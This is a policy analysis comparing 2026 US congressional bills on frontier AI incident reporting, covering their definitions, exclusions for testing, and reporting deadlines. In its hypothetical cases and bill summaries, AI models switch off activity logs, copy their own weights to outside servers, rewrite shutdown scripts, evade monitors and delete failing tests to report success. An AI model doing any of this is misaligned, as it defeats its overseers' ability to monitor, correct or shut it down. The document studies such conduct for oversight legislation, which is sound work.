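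The other bill of July 23 was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the formal version of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, counts three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Four of the six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, which should help the bill there, but it could stall in either committee.

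The FRONTIER Act is the most elaborate of the summer's bills. A new under secretary of commerce would oversee frontier developers. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports.

The bill's sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours between June and July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers, which would make clear who has to report even if the reports stayed private.

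These bills competed with many others. Restrepo describes lawmakers introducing dozens of AI bills within a few weeks of July, on subjects from elections to agriculture.

### The Senate leaders' talks

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned, said publicly that they feared the companies' products could threaten human survival. Industry leaders then called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world.

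The senators with the most power over such a bill were John Thune (R-S.D.), the majority leader; Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.), the leading Democrat in the talks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan, describes the terms under discussion. Developers would owe a "duty of care", meaning that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. If the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

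Those terms are about preventing harm. The Reuters account mentions no duty to report an incident to the government or anyone else. An auditor with access to a company's systems might find out about one, depending on when the auditor came and what they asked to see.

President Trump made the talks look much less promising. On September 14 he said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson (R-La.) signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess running past the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

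Sponsors of the older bills took the opportunity to press for them. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938, citing the summer's incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms". Lieu publicly promoted the Kill Switch Act and privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House. None of these efforts led to a vote before the recess.

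### The dispute over state laws

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters described the override as limited to state laws on certain risks from AI models. The question of whether to override state laws, known as preemption, has held up federal AI legislation for years. California has the only state law on frontier AI incidents known to have taken effect, and New York's is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them with a federal reporting duty, the government would hear about fewer incidents than it does now.

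Cruz has long argued for federal rules to replace what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws. Following one law instead of fifty would save a national developer money. But the argument is weaker for incident reports than for most AI regulation, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically and differ mainly in their deadlines and which offices developers must notify.

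Opponents of preemption fear that the federal replacement would be weaker than the laws it displaced. On September 16, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed, binding safety standards set by the government, and mandatory independent audits. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they complain that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". However, none of their three demands is for incidents to be reported or made public.

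How much harm preemption would do depends largely on whether a federal reporting duty comes with it. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws, but it included a reporting duty with the same 15-day deadline as California's. Under that draft, the main change might have been which government held the report. The terms reported from the Senate talks included preemption but no known reporting duty, which would have been worse for anyone who wants incidents on record.

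Moran's H.R. 9477 has no clause that overrides state reporting laws, but it would limit what states could do with the federal reports. Nobody could use a state or local disclosure law to obtain them, and state and local governments could not use the information in them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill's bar on using a report as evidence applies to any civil or criminal case, so it would cover state courts.

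The debate over preempting state AI laws has shifted considerably since 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "too blunt". The limit on state regulation in the June draft would have lasted three years. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observes that by December 4, 2026, there were three comprehensive frontier AI proposals, none of which would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The proposals are some evidence of a shift, but Democrats wrote most of them, and they don't show what Cruz or the White House would accept.

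### Late September: a transparency bill, an objection and an accord

On September 24 a separate group of senators announced a transparency bill. Its sponsors are Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma. Gold reported that the FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure rules, which would apply only to some AI companies. Bipartisan sponsorship is a good start because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the senators announced the bill just before the pre-election recess, which left almost no time for a committee to take it up.

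The Senate came closest to passing a bill of this kind on September 29, when supporters of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act asked the chamber to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, which blocked it.

The Senate never voted on the bill, so Cruz's objection did not defeat it. But his opposition was an especially difficult problem for the bill because he chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and two weeks earlier he had been negotiating a broader bill of his own with Thune, the majority leader.

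On the day of the objection, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, the accord's first deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

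These steps concern how companies organize and check their safety work, and none commits the companies to telling the public about an incident. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot create a legal duty to disclose.

### New proposals since October

Senators Jim Banks (R-Ind.) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-N.Y.) proposed the first new bill of the autumn, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described it on October 8. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to tell the department about thefts of model weights, sabotage, evasions of safeguards and other worrying behavior by their models. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their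 submissions were still accurate.

A bill that sets terms for defense contracts is a smaller step for Congress than a law for the whole industry, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline the work. But it would not cover a developer without a large defense deal, however dangerous its models were. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026 and left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. The public would also learn little, because the reports would go to the Defense Department.

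Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October for addressing "catastrophic" risks from AI. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released draft legislation on the same day to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Cantwell had already weighed in on the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar. Her separate framework suggests that the two parties had not agreed on a common text, though it doesn't prove that the talks had failed.

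The most ambitious proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the House, Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, but Trahan said they were still talking.

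All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, a provision that would have been relevant to Hugging Face. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

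In their comparison, the proposals differ over licensing, testing and liability, but not over prompt public notice of incidents. Public notice has not been a main issue in the wider debate since the summer either. Members of Congress began in June by asking how the government would find out that something had gone wrong, and by December the leading proposals were mostly about stopping dangerous models before release.

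As far as the public record shows, no committee has reported any of the incident bills to its full chamber. AI came up in congressional hearings in early December, but the best-attended subject was the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

### The annual defense bill

The annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), is the most likely way for a small AI provision to pass before the session ends. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act on June 16, and the House passed its own on July 22. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. The House published a version the same day, but the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The bill had not yet become law.

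In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee was reportedly proposing, in connection with the defense bill, a protected disclosure program for AI incidents in the Defense Department. The program would let people report failures and weaknesses in military AI systems without fear of punishment. It would cover battlefield failures, which the bills aimed at developers mostly miss.

The evidence for this program is thin. It comes from *Congress Proposes National AI Incident Reporting System Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), a summary on the security news aggregator ThreatCluster. According to the same summary, Congress is considering a national AI Incident Reporting Hub, which closely resembles the hub that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed in 2024. The summary may wrongly describe a think tank's recommendation as a plan in Congress, and its account of the committee may contain the same error.

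The December text gives the program little support so far. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests. Its titles on procurement and research list no section about AI incidents. The closest is Section 234, a pilot program on automated tools for securing the data in AI systems, not for reporting failures. A reporting provision could still be elsewhere in the bill, for example in the division that authorizes intelligence programs.

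### What lapses on January 3, 2027

The table gives the position on December 8, 2026, less than four weeks before the 119th Congress ends.

| Proposal | Chamber and sponsors | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 2025 | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | House: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 4, 2026 | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
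| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | House: Moran (R) | June 25, 2026 | Introduced |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Senate: Warner (D) | July 21, 2026 | Introduced, no co-sponsors listed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), four others | July 23, 2026 | Referred to two committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | Introduced |
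| AI transparency bill | Senate: Coons (D), Britt (R), Schatz (D), Lankford (R) | September 24, 2026 | Announced |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Senate | By September 29, 2026 | Cruz blocked unanimous consent |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Senate: Banks (R), Gillibrand (D) | By October 8, 2026 | Proposed |
| Cantwell framework | Senate: Cantwell (D) | October 2026 | Published |
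| MONITOR Act | Senate: Schiff (D) | December 3, 2026 | Announced for introduction |
| SAFE AI Act | House: Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | December 2026 | Discussion draft |

Every introduced bill in the table will lapse on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. With so little time left, a bill would almost certainly have to be attached to the defense bill or another must-pass bill. The drafts and the Cantwell framework have no formal status, so they cannot lapse. State laws and the White House accord do not depend on the congressional calendar.

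Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where some may do better. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January. Cruz would then lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Lieu's select committee would have a better chance. Bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has said that existing law is enough.

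## What would count as a reportable incident?

Sponsors who reintroduce their bills in 2027 will probably start from the 2026 texts, which differ on what a company would have to report. Two of the three House bills would require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights. Only one would require a developer to report discovering that its model was good at hacking.

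### Which models and which companies

H.R. 9477, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, requires the Commerce Department to identify the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. No company has to report until the department has done so. The department would have 180 days, so if Congress had enacted the bill on December 8, 2026, the deadline would have been June 6, 2027. Agencies often miss such deadlines, as the delays to CIRCIA show.

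H.R. 9477 sets no minimum revenue and also covers companies that modify someone else's model. A small startup that downloaded a model and retrained it for hacking could become a covered developer if the retraining pushed the model over a threshold.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a frontier model in the statute itself as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must report incidents.

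The FRONTIER Act also has two higher tiers, which determine who needs audits and who must register. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded company with very little revenue could therefore stay out of both tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a startup worth $32 billion. A company like that would still have to report incidents if its training runs were large enough.

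The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. The restriction is odd because the same clause requires the department to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives numbered H.R. 9917, combines the two approaches. It sets initial definitions and has the Department of Homeland Security update them within 90 days and then every year. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

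- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that incorporates one.
- It gives outsiders access to that system through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These conditions describe a seller of AI services more than a developer. They could cover a software company that built its products on another firm's model and never trained one, but they would not cover a developer that kept its models entirely to itself. The computing test also depends on current cloud prices, so if computing gets cheaper, the same model could be just above the threshold in 2026 and below it a few years later.

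### The seven kinds of reportable activity in H.R. 9477

Moran's bill has the longest list. A covered developer would have to report any of the following:

1. The model behaves as if it is trying to evade human oversight. Examples include deceiving its operators, getting around safeguards, resisting shutdown and seeking access that nobody has granted it.
2. Someone steals the model's weights or gains unauthorized access to them, or makes an attempt that the developer thinks had a credible prospect of success. Signs that the model is trying to copy out its own weights also count.
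3. The model has capabilities that could materially help people attack important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure.
4. The model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI.
5. The model has capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them. Specialists call this kind of help "uplift".
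6. One of the events above was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards.
7. Anything else that Commerce adds by rule because it relates to serious harm to national security or public safety.

The entry on evading oversight has no minimum level of seriousness. Suppose a coding assistant finds an administrator's password in a file and tries it without being told to. The assistant has attempted to gain unauthorized access, and its developer would have to report this to the Secretary of Commerce, just as it would have to report an escape. A developer with millions of users might see many such attempts. Under the bill, Commerce must minimize "undue reporting burden", so the department could perhaps let companies report minor cases in batches.

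The entry on weights is better drafted in this respect. Large companies face constant intrusion attempts, and the entry covers an attempt only if it had a credible prospect of success.

The words "when unprompted" may exclude almost everything from the entry on AI research, because models usually do research when an engineer has told them to. A developer could argue that such work never counts, however much it speeds up the next model. The drafters may have meant "without special coaching", which would be a more sensible test, but the text doesn't include that wording.

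The near-miss entry would mostly matter for misuse by customers, because the list already covers attempts at evasion and credible attempts at theft. For example, a user might get working instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot, then be arrested for an unrelated crime before buying the ingredients. The developer would have to report the episode even if it had already told Commerce that the model could provide such instructions.

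Commerce can add to the list, but the bill gives it no power to remove entries. If an entry produced thousands of useless reports, the department could only interpret it narrowly or ask Congress to change the law.

### When misbehavior in a test counts

Developers provoke bad behavior in tests so they can study it. A law that made every such result reportable would overwhelm the agency with reports and give companies a reason to test less. But excluding everything that happens during a test would leave out real escapes, including the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

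H.R. 9477 excludes behavior from its entry on evading oversight only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior is the sole cause of it, the model is not in production use, and the behavior is not "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition is the most important and the hardest to apply. It requires a developer to predict whether a model that schemed in an artificial scenario would do the same with customers.

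The exclusion does not cover dangerous capabilities. If a test shows that a model can help someone build a weapon, the result is reportable. Tests are the main way to find such capabilities, so the entry would have little effect if it excluded test results.

The entry on weights has its own, ambiguous wording. It covers a model that appears to be trying to transfer its weights "outside of a testing environment". This could mean that the model must be trying to move the weights out of the test environment, in which case an attempted escape during a test counts. It could also mean that the attempt must happen outside a test, in which case an attempt during a test doesn't count. The first reading fits the word order better and is more useful.

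The FRONTIER Act excludes tests only from its provision on deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. The AI Kill Switch Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, excludes everything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of a covered incident. It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model has broken out, because the environment is no longer controlled. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so a company's lawyers could easily argue that the exclusion still applies.

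### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The FRONTIER Act takes the term "critical safety incident" and the four kinds of event it covers from the state laws: unauthorized access to a model's weights, including copying or altering them; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; and deception of the developer. It also appears to borrow much of the states' reporting form, based on the description of New York's form in IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*.

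The sponsors dropped an important condition from the state definitions, which required that a theft of weights or a loss of control had led to death or injury. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the four triggers require no harm.

The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. As in California, the incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model evading control. But the weapons also include cyber weapons, and the help only has to be unavailable to the public, while California requires expert-level help.

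The bill defines 22 terms but not "loss of control", which may become its most disputed phrase now that it no longer depends on an injury. If engineers shut a model down within an hour, the developer could say that it never lost control, while a regulator could say that it had lost control until the shutdown. The bill lets the under secretary who would run the system prescribe formats and procedures for reports, but it does not specifically tell anyone to define the term.

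### Loss of control in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act does define loss of control, as the pursuit of any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- The system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting.
- It changes its safety restrictions without permission.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
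- It gains unauthorized access to its own weights.

But these are only examples. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the definition has no exception for trivial cases.

The other covered incidents are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. That last threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, although it counts deaths but not injuries.

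The bill is about AI systems that act against their owners' wishes, so its list of incidents does not cover people stealing model weights, such as a spy who copies a model onto a hard drive. An agency that relied on the bill for its information might never hear about such a theft, even though it is among the most serious AI security incidents possible.

The definition also determines when Homeland Security could restrict a model or shut it down. Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the target as systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", but the department could issue orders in response to any incident within the definition, limited only by a requirement that the response be proportionate.

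Using one definition of an incident for both reporting and shutdown orders is probably a mistake. The definition needs to be broad for an agency to learn from small failures, but narrow if it can trigger the shutdown of a product used by millions of people. Companies would also have a strong reason to interpret it narrowly, because admitting to an incident would expose them to a shutdown order. A separate, stricter test for shutdown would solve the problem.

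### The Senate bills

Warner's S. 5061, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has the broadest definitions, which is workable because the bill doesn't require anyone to report anything. They cover AI systems of any size, from a hospital's scheduling software to a frontier model.

A safety incident is an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system's operation will endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident is an event that materially increases the risk that outsiders will extract information about a system without authorization, or that increases their ability to manipulate it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that would run the database, would have 180 days to publish nonbinding examples of what "materially increases" means.

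S. 5061 also distinguishes an incident from a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit. Vulnerabilities would go into the government's existing catalogs of software flaws. Most of the other bills lack this distinction. It is useful because a method for getting around a model's safeguards is a vulnerability as soon as someone finds it, though there may be no incident until someone uses it.

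Two other Senate bills are difficult to compare with these. The transparency bill from Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford might require companies to disclose incidents, or only facts about their models. In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same four senators compared the documents that companies publish about their models to nutrition labels, and urged companies to disclose new developments in security and user safety. A bill along those lines could cover incidents, though a nutrition label mostly describes a product as sold.

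The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Cruz blocked in September, is even harder to classify. Its title suggests rules for managing risk, which may or may not include a duty to report failures.

The table compares the four bills with published definitions.

| | H.R. 9477 (Moran) | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | S. 5061 (Warner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Commerce decides within 180 days | More than 10^26 training operations | More than $100 million of computing | Any AI system |
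| Covered companies | Developers, and those who modify a model past a threshold | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Providers earning at least $500 million from the technology | None, since reports are voluntary |
| Theft of weights by people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capability alone | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Loss of control | Covered under evading oversight | Yes, but undefined | Yes, broadly defined | Yes, if it raises the risk of harm |
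| Must harm have occurred? | No | For one trigger in four | For one kind of incident in four | No |
| Events during tests | Partly excluded | Excluded for deception only | Excluded | Included |
| Role of "national security" | An alternative to public safety | A reason to withhold details | A factor in updating coverage | Part of the definition of a frontier model |

### Is a dangerous capability an incident?

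Three of the seven entries in H.R. 9477 describe capabilities, whether or not the model has used them on anyone. The case for including them is strong. If a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the government would want to know before anyone attempts an attack. A definition limited to events would not require a report until then.

But a capability is hard to report as an incident. The deadline in Moran's bill applies to activity that "has occurred", and a capability does not occur on a particular day. A model may solve 20 percent of a set of hacking problems in March, 35 percent in April and 60 percent in June. Its developer could choose almost any date in that period as the day the skill became a serious risk.

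The bill makes this worse by requiring Commerce, when it chooses which models to cover, to give particular weight to whether a model is capable of reportable activity. A model that Commerce covers because it could help hackers may therefore trigger a report on its first day under the law, and so may each of its successors. Such reports would resemble product documentation more than news of an incident.

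The FRONTIER Act handles capabilities separately from incidents. Developers would publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. S. 5061 would have providers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, so that the government could measure the model's capabilities itself.

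Either arrangement suits gradual progress better than an incident report does, but handles sudden discoveries less well. If a developer learned the day after sending its quarterly summary that an internal model could attack power grids, the FRONTIER Act might not require it to tell Commerce for another three months. Moran's bill would require it to do so within a week.

A better rule might define a reportable incident as a test result that crosses a threshold set in advance. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had crossed a critical safety threshold was such an event, with a date anyone could check. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a developer choosing its own could set it high enough to avoid reporting.

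### Must someone have been hurt?

Older proposals usually counted an incident as reportable only if it caused harm. S. 4495, which the previous U.S. Congress considered but did not pass, defined an "adverse incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to results such as death, damage to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition is easy to apply because investigators can usually establish whether someone has died. But like California's law, it would not cover the theft of a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

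The 2026 bills mostly replaced this requirement with the developer's own judgments about what might have happened or might still happen. Early warning of danger requires such judgments, and relying on them seems reasonable for thefts and escapes, which at least leave traces. It is less clearly reasonable for incidents defined by phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", which proved very hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face.

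A definition that doesn't require harm can still exclude a deadly accident. Suppose a frontier model that helps run a power grid misreads a sensor and cuts off a city's power in winter, killing 15 people. The model did not evade oversight, nobody stole anything, and the failure had nothing to do with hacking, AI research or weapons. Moran's bill would require a report only if Commerce had added such accidents to the list. The FRONTIER Act would require one only if the number of dead and seriously injured passed 50 and someone could show that the model had evaded control or met one of the other conditions. Only the AI Kill Switch Act, with its threshold of 10 deaths from unintended conduct, clearly covers this case.

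The simplest remedy would be to include both kinds of trigger, one for specified dangers and another for serious harm of any kind. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to this, but its list of dangers leaves out the theft of model weights.

### What "national security" adds

The definitions of an incident in these bills depend little on national security. In H.R. 9477, five of the seven entries mention it, always with public safety as an alternative. The entry on weapons, for example, covers capabilities that could pose serious risks to either. The entries on evading oversight and on model weights mention neither, so theft of model weights is reportable regardless of who commits it.

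This makes the lack of a definition less of a problem. A developer could not avoid reporting a cyber capability by arguing that it threatened only hospitals, not the nation, because a threat to hospitals is a threat to public safety. The phrase would matter on its own only for a danger to the state that put no member of the public at risk, such as a model that could locate American submarines from public data. None of the specific entries covers such a danger, so Commerce would have to add it by rule.

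The FRONTIER Act does not use the phrase "national security" in any of its triggers. The phrase appears mainly where the bill allows someone to withhold information. For instance, a developer may redact its published documents to protect national security, or postpone a report on a model it has deployed confidentially for security reasons. In the AI Kill Switch Act, a system's potential to advance national-security capabilities is one factor for Homeland Security to consider when it updates the list of covered companies and systems.

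None of these bills requires faster reporting on the basis of national security. Moran's bill requires it for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and the FRONTIER Act requires it for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, that could threaten the country for years without meeting either test in the first week after the theft.

The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, excludes the risks of lawful federal activity, including military use, from its definition of catastrophic risk. Theft of weights and loss of control do not depend on that definition, so a developer would still have to report them for a model in military use. The bill would not cover a targeting error by a model that was following its operators' instructions.

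### Three invented cases

Suppose that a company is large enough for every bill to cover it, and that Commerce has already designated its models.

In the first case, the company uses one of its released models to maintain its own data centers. One night the model switches off an activity log, copies its weights to a rented server and starts a second copy of itself there. Engineers discover this in the morning and delete the copy. Nobody loses money or data. All three House bills require a report. Moran's covers the evasion and the copying. The FRONTIER Act covers the removal of the weights, even if the company insists that it never lost control. The AI Kill Switch Act applies because the model subverted a monitoring mechanism and gained access to its own weights. The company could also submit the incident to Warner's database.

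In the second case, a hospital uses the company's chatbot to check prescriptions. The chatbot misplaces a decimal point and recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and two patients die. None of the House bills requires the company to report this. The chatbot made an error while pursuing its operators' intended goal, and two deaths are too few to meet either harm-based threshold. S. 5061 would allow a voluntary report. The deaths are more serious than anything in the first case, but the House bills mostly cover signs of a larger danger, and other law already deals with medical errors.

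In the third case, testers check whether an unreleased model will resist shutdown. They tell the model that it is managing a patient's care and that engineers will switch it off at noon. In 4 runs out of 100, it rewrites the shutdown script so that the script does nothing. Some of the company's engineers attribute this to the contrived story. Others have found a customer's log in which an earlier, released model delayed a shutdown command.

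The AI Kill Switch Act excludes this case because it happened in structured testing. The FRONTIER Act probably doesn't cover it either, since the testers could stop the model at any time and had designed the evaluation to elicit resistance. Under H.R. 9477, the answer depends on whether the behavior is indicative of what the model would do in deployment. The customer's log suggests that it is, and a cautious company would report it. A less cautious one could argue that the log concerns a different model, that 4 percent is a low rate and that no customer would ever tell the model such a story. Commerce could make the requirement clearer in its guidelines, for example by requiring a report whenever records of a related model's real use show a similar event.

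## How fast would a company have to report, and what if it did not?

A company may already have missed the deadline by the time it decides that an incident is reportable, depending on which event the law counts the deadline from.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer uses one of its own frontier models to maintain its servers, and the following happens in 2027:

- Monday, March 1: The model's activity log goes blank for 40 minutes. Engineers assume the logging software crashed.
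- Thursday, March 4: An engineer finds that the model itself switched off the log, and that a file about the size of its weights left the network during the gap.
- Monday, March 22: Investigators confirm that the model copied its weights to a rented server.
- Monday, March 29: The company's safety committee meets and formally determines that a reportable incident occurred.

Suppose also that the law allows seven days. If the clock starts when the company "knows, or reasonably believes" that an incident occurred, the report is due on March 11, because the evidence of March 4 would convince most people. If the clock starts when the company "has determined" that an incident occurred, the report is due on April 5, which is 25 days later. The company could gain another week by postponing the committee meeting. The SEC's four-day rule for public companies has the same weakness.

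Under a reasonable-belief trigger, a company does not have to report every glitch. On March 1 the engineers had an ordinary explanation for the blank log, and nothing yet contradicted it.

The three House bills word their triggers differently. The House text of Moran's H.R. 9477 uses "knows, or reasonably believes". Read literally, this requires someone at the company to hold the belief. If the engineers had kept insisting after March 4 that the software had crashed, the company could argue that it never believed anything else.

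The FRONTIER Act closes that gap by starting the clock when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if nobody draws that conclusion. The AI Kill Switch Act has the vaguest trigger. Its clock starts when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, which could be March 4 or March 22.

None of the three bills specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the engineer who made the discovery on March 4 told no one until March 15, the company might argue that its reporting period began on March 15. A rule that counted only what executives knew would reward companies where bad news is slow to reach them. Commerce could settle this question in its guidelines under Moran's bill.

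The FRONTIER Act does use a "determines" trigger for the licensed outside auditors who would assess the very largest developers. An auditor would have seven days to report after determining that an earlier favorable assessment no longer held, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce after determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The trigger is more natural for auditors because their job is to reach conclusions. But the developer chooses its auditor, and an auditor could delay the deadline by putting off an awkward conclusion.

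### The deadlines in each bill

| Bill | Trigger | Ordinary deadline | Urgent deadline | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 (Moran) | Company knows or reasonably believes | 7 days, or less if Commerce chooses | Faster, but Commerce would set the time | Required |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours from discovery, to law enforcement | Allowed |
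| AI Kill Switch Act | Company becomes aware | 15 days | None | Not mentioned |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | None, since reports are voluntary | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Coons-Britt-Schatz-Lankford bill | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Not reported | Reportedly 30 days | Reportedly 72 hours, for an imminent threat to national security | Not reported |

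In the example, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would fall on Sunday, March 7, because its 72 hours include weekends. Moran's would fall on March 11. The Kill Switch Act's would fall on March 19 or April 6, depending on when the company became "aware".

The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, a change that the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called "probably a good call" after an eventful week. The deadlines may have changed again since July, because Trahan has revised the bill and a committee may have approved it with amendments. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, highlighted a measure with incident reporting and outside audits that is probably the FRONTIER Act.

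The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is strangely long for a bill about emergencies. An internal appeal of a shutdown order would take only about a week, with 48 hours for the company to ask Homeland Security to reconsider and five days for the department to answer. The department might well learn about a dangerous model from the news before the company reported it.

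The 21-day deadline in S. 5061 applies to giving the National Security Agency access to a model before release, not to reporting incidents. The U.S. Senate text allows up to a year to set up the voluntary incident database.

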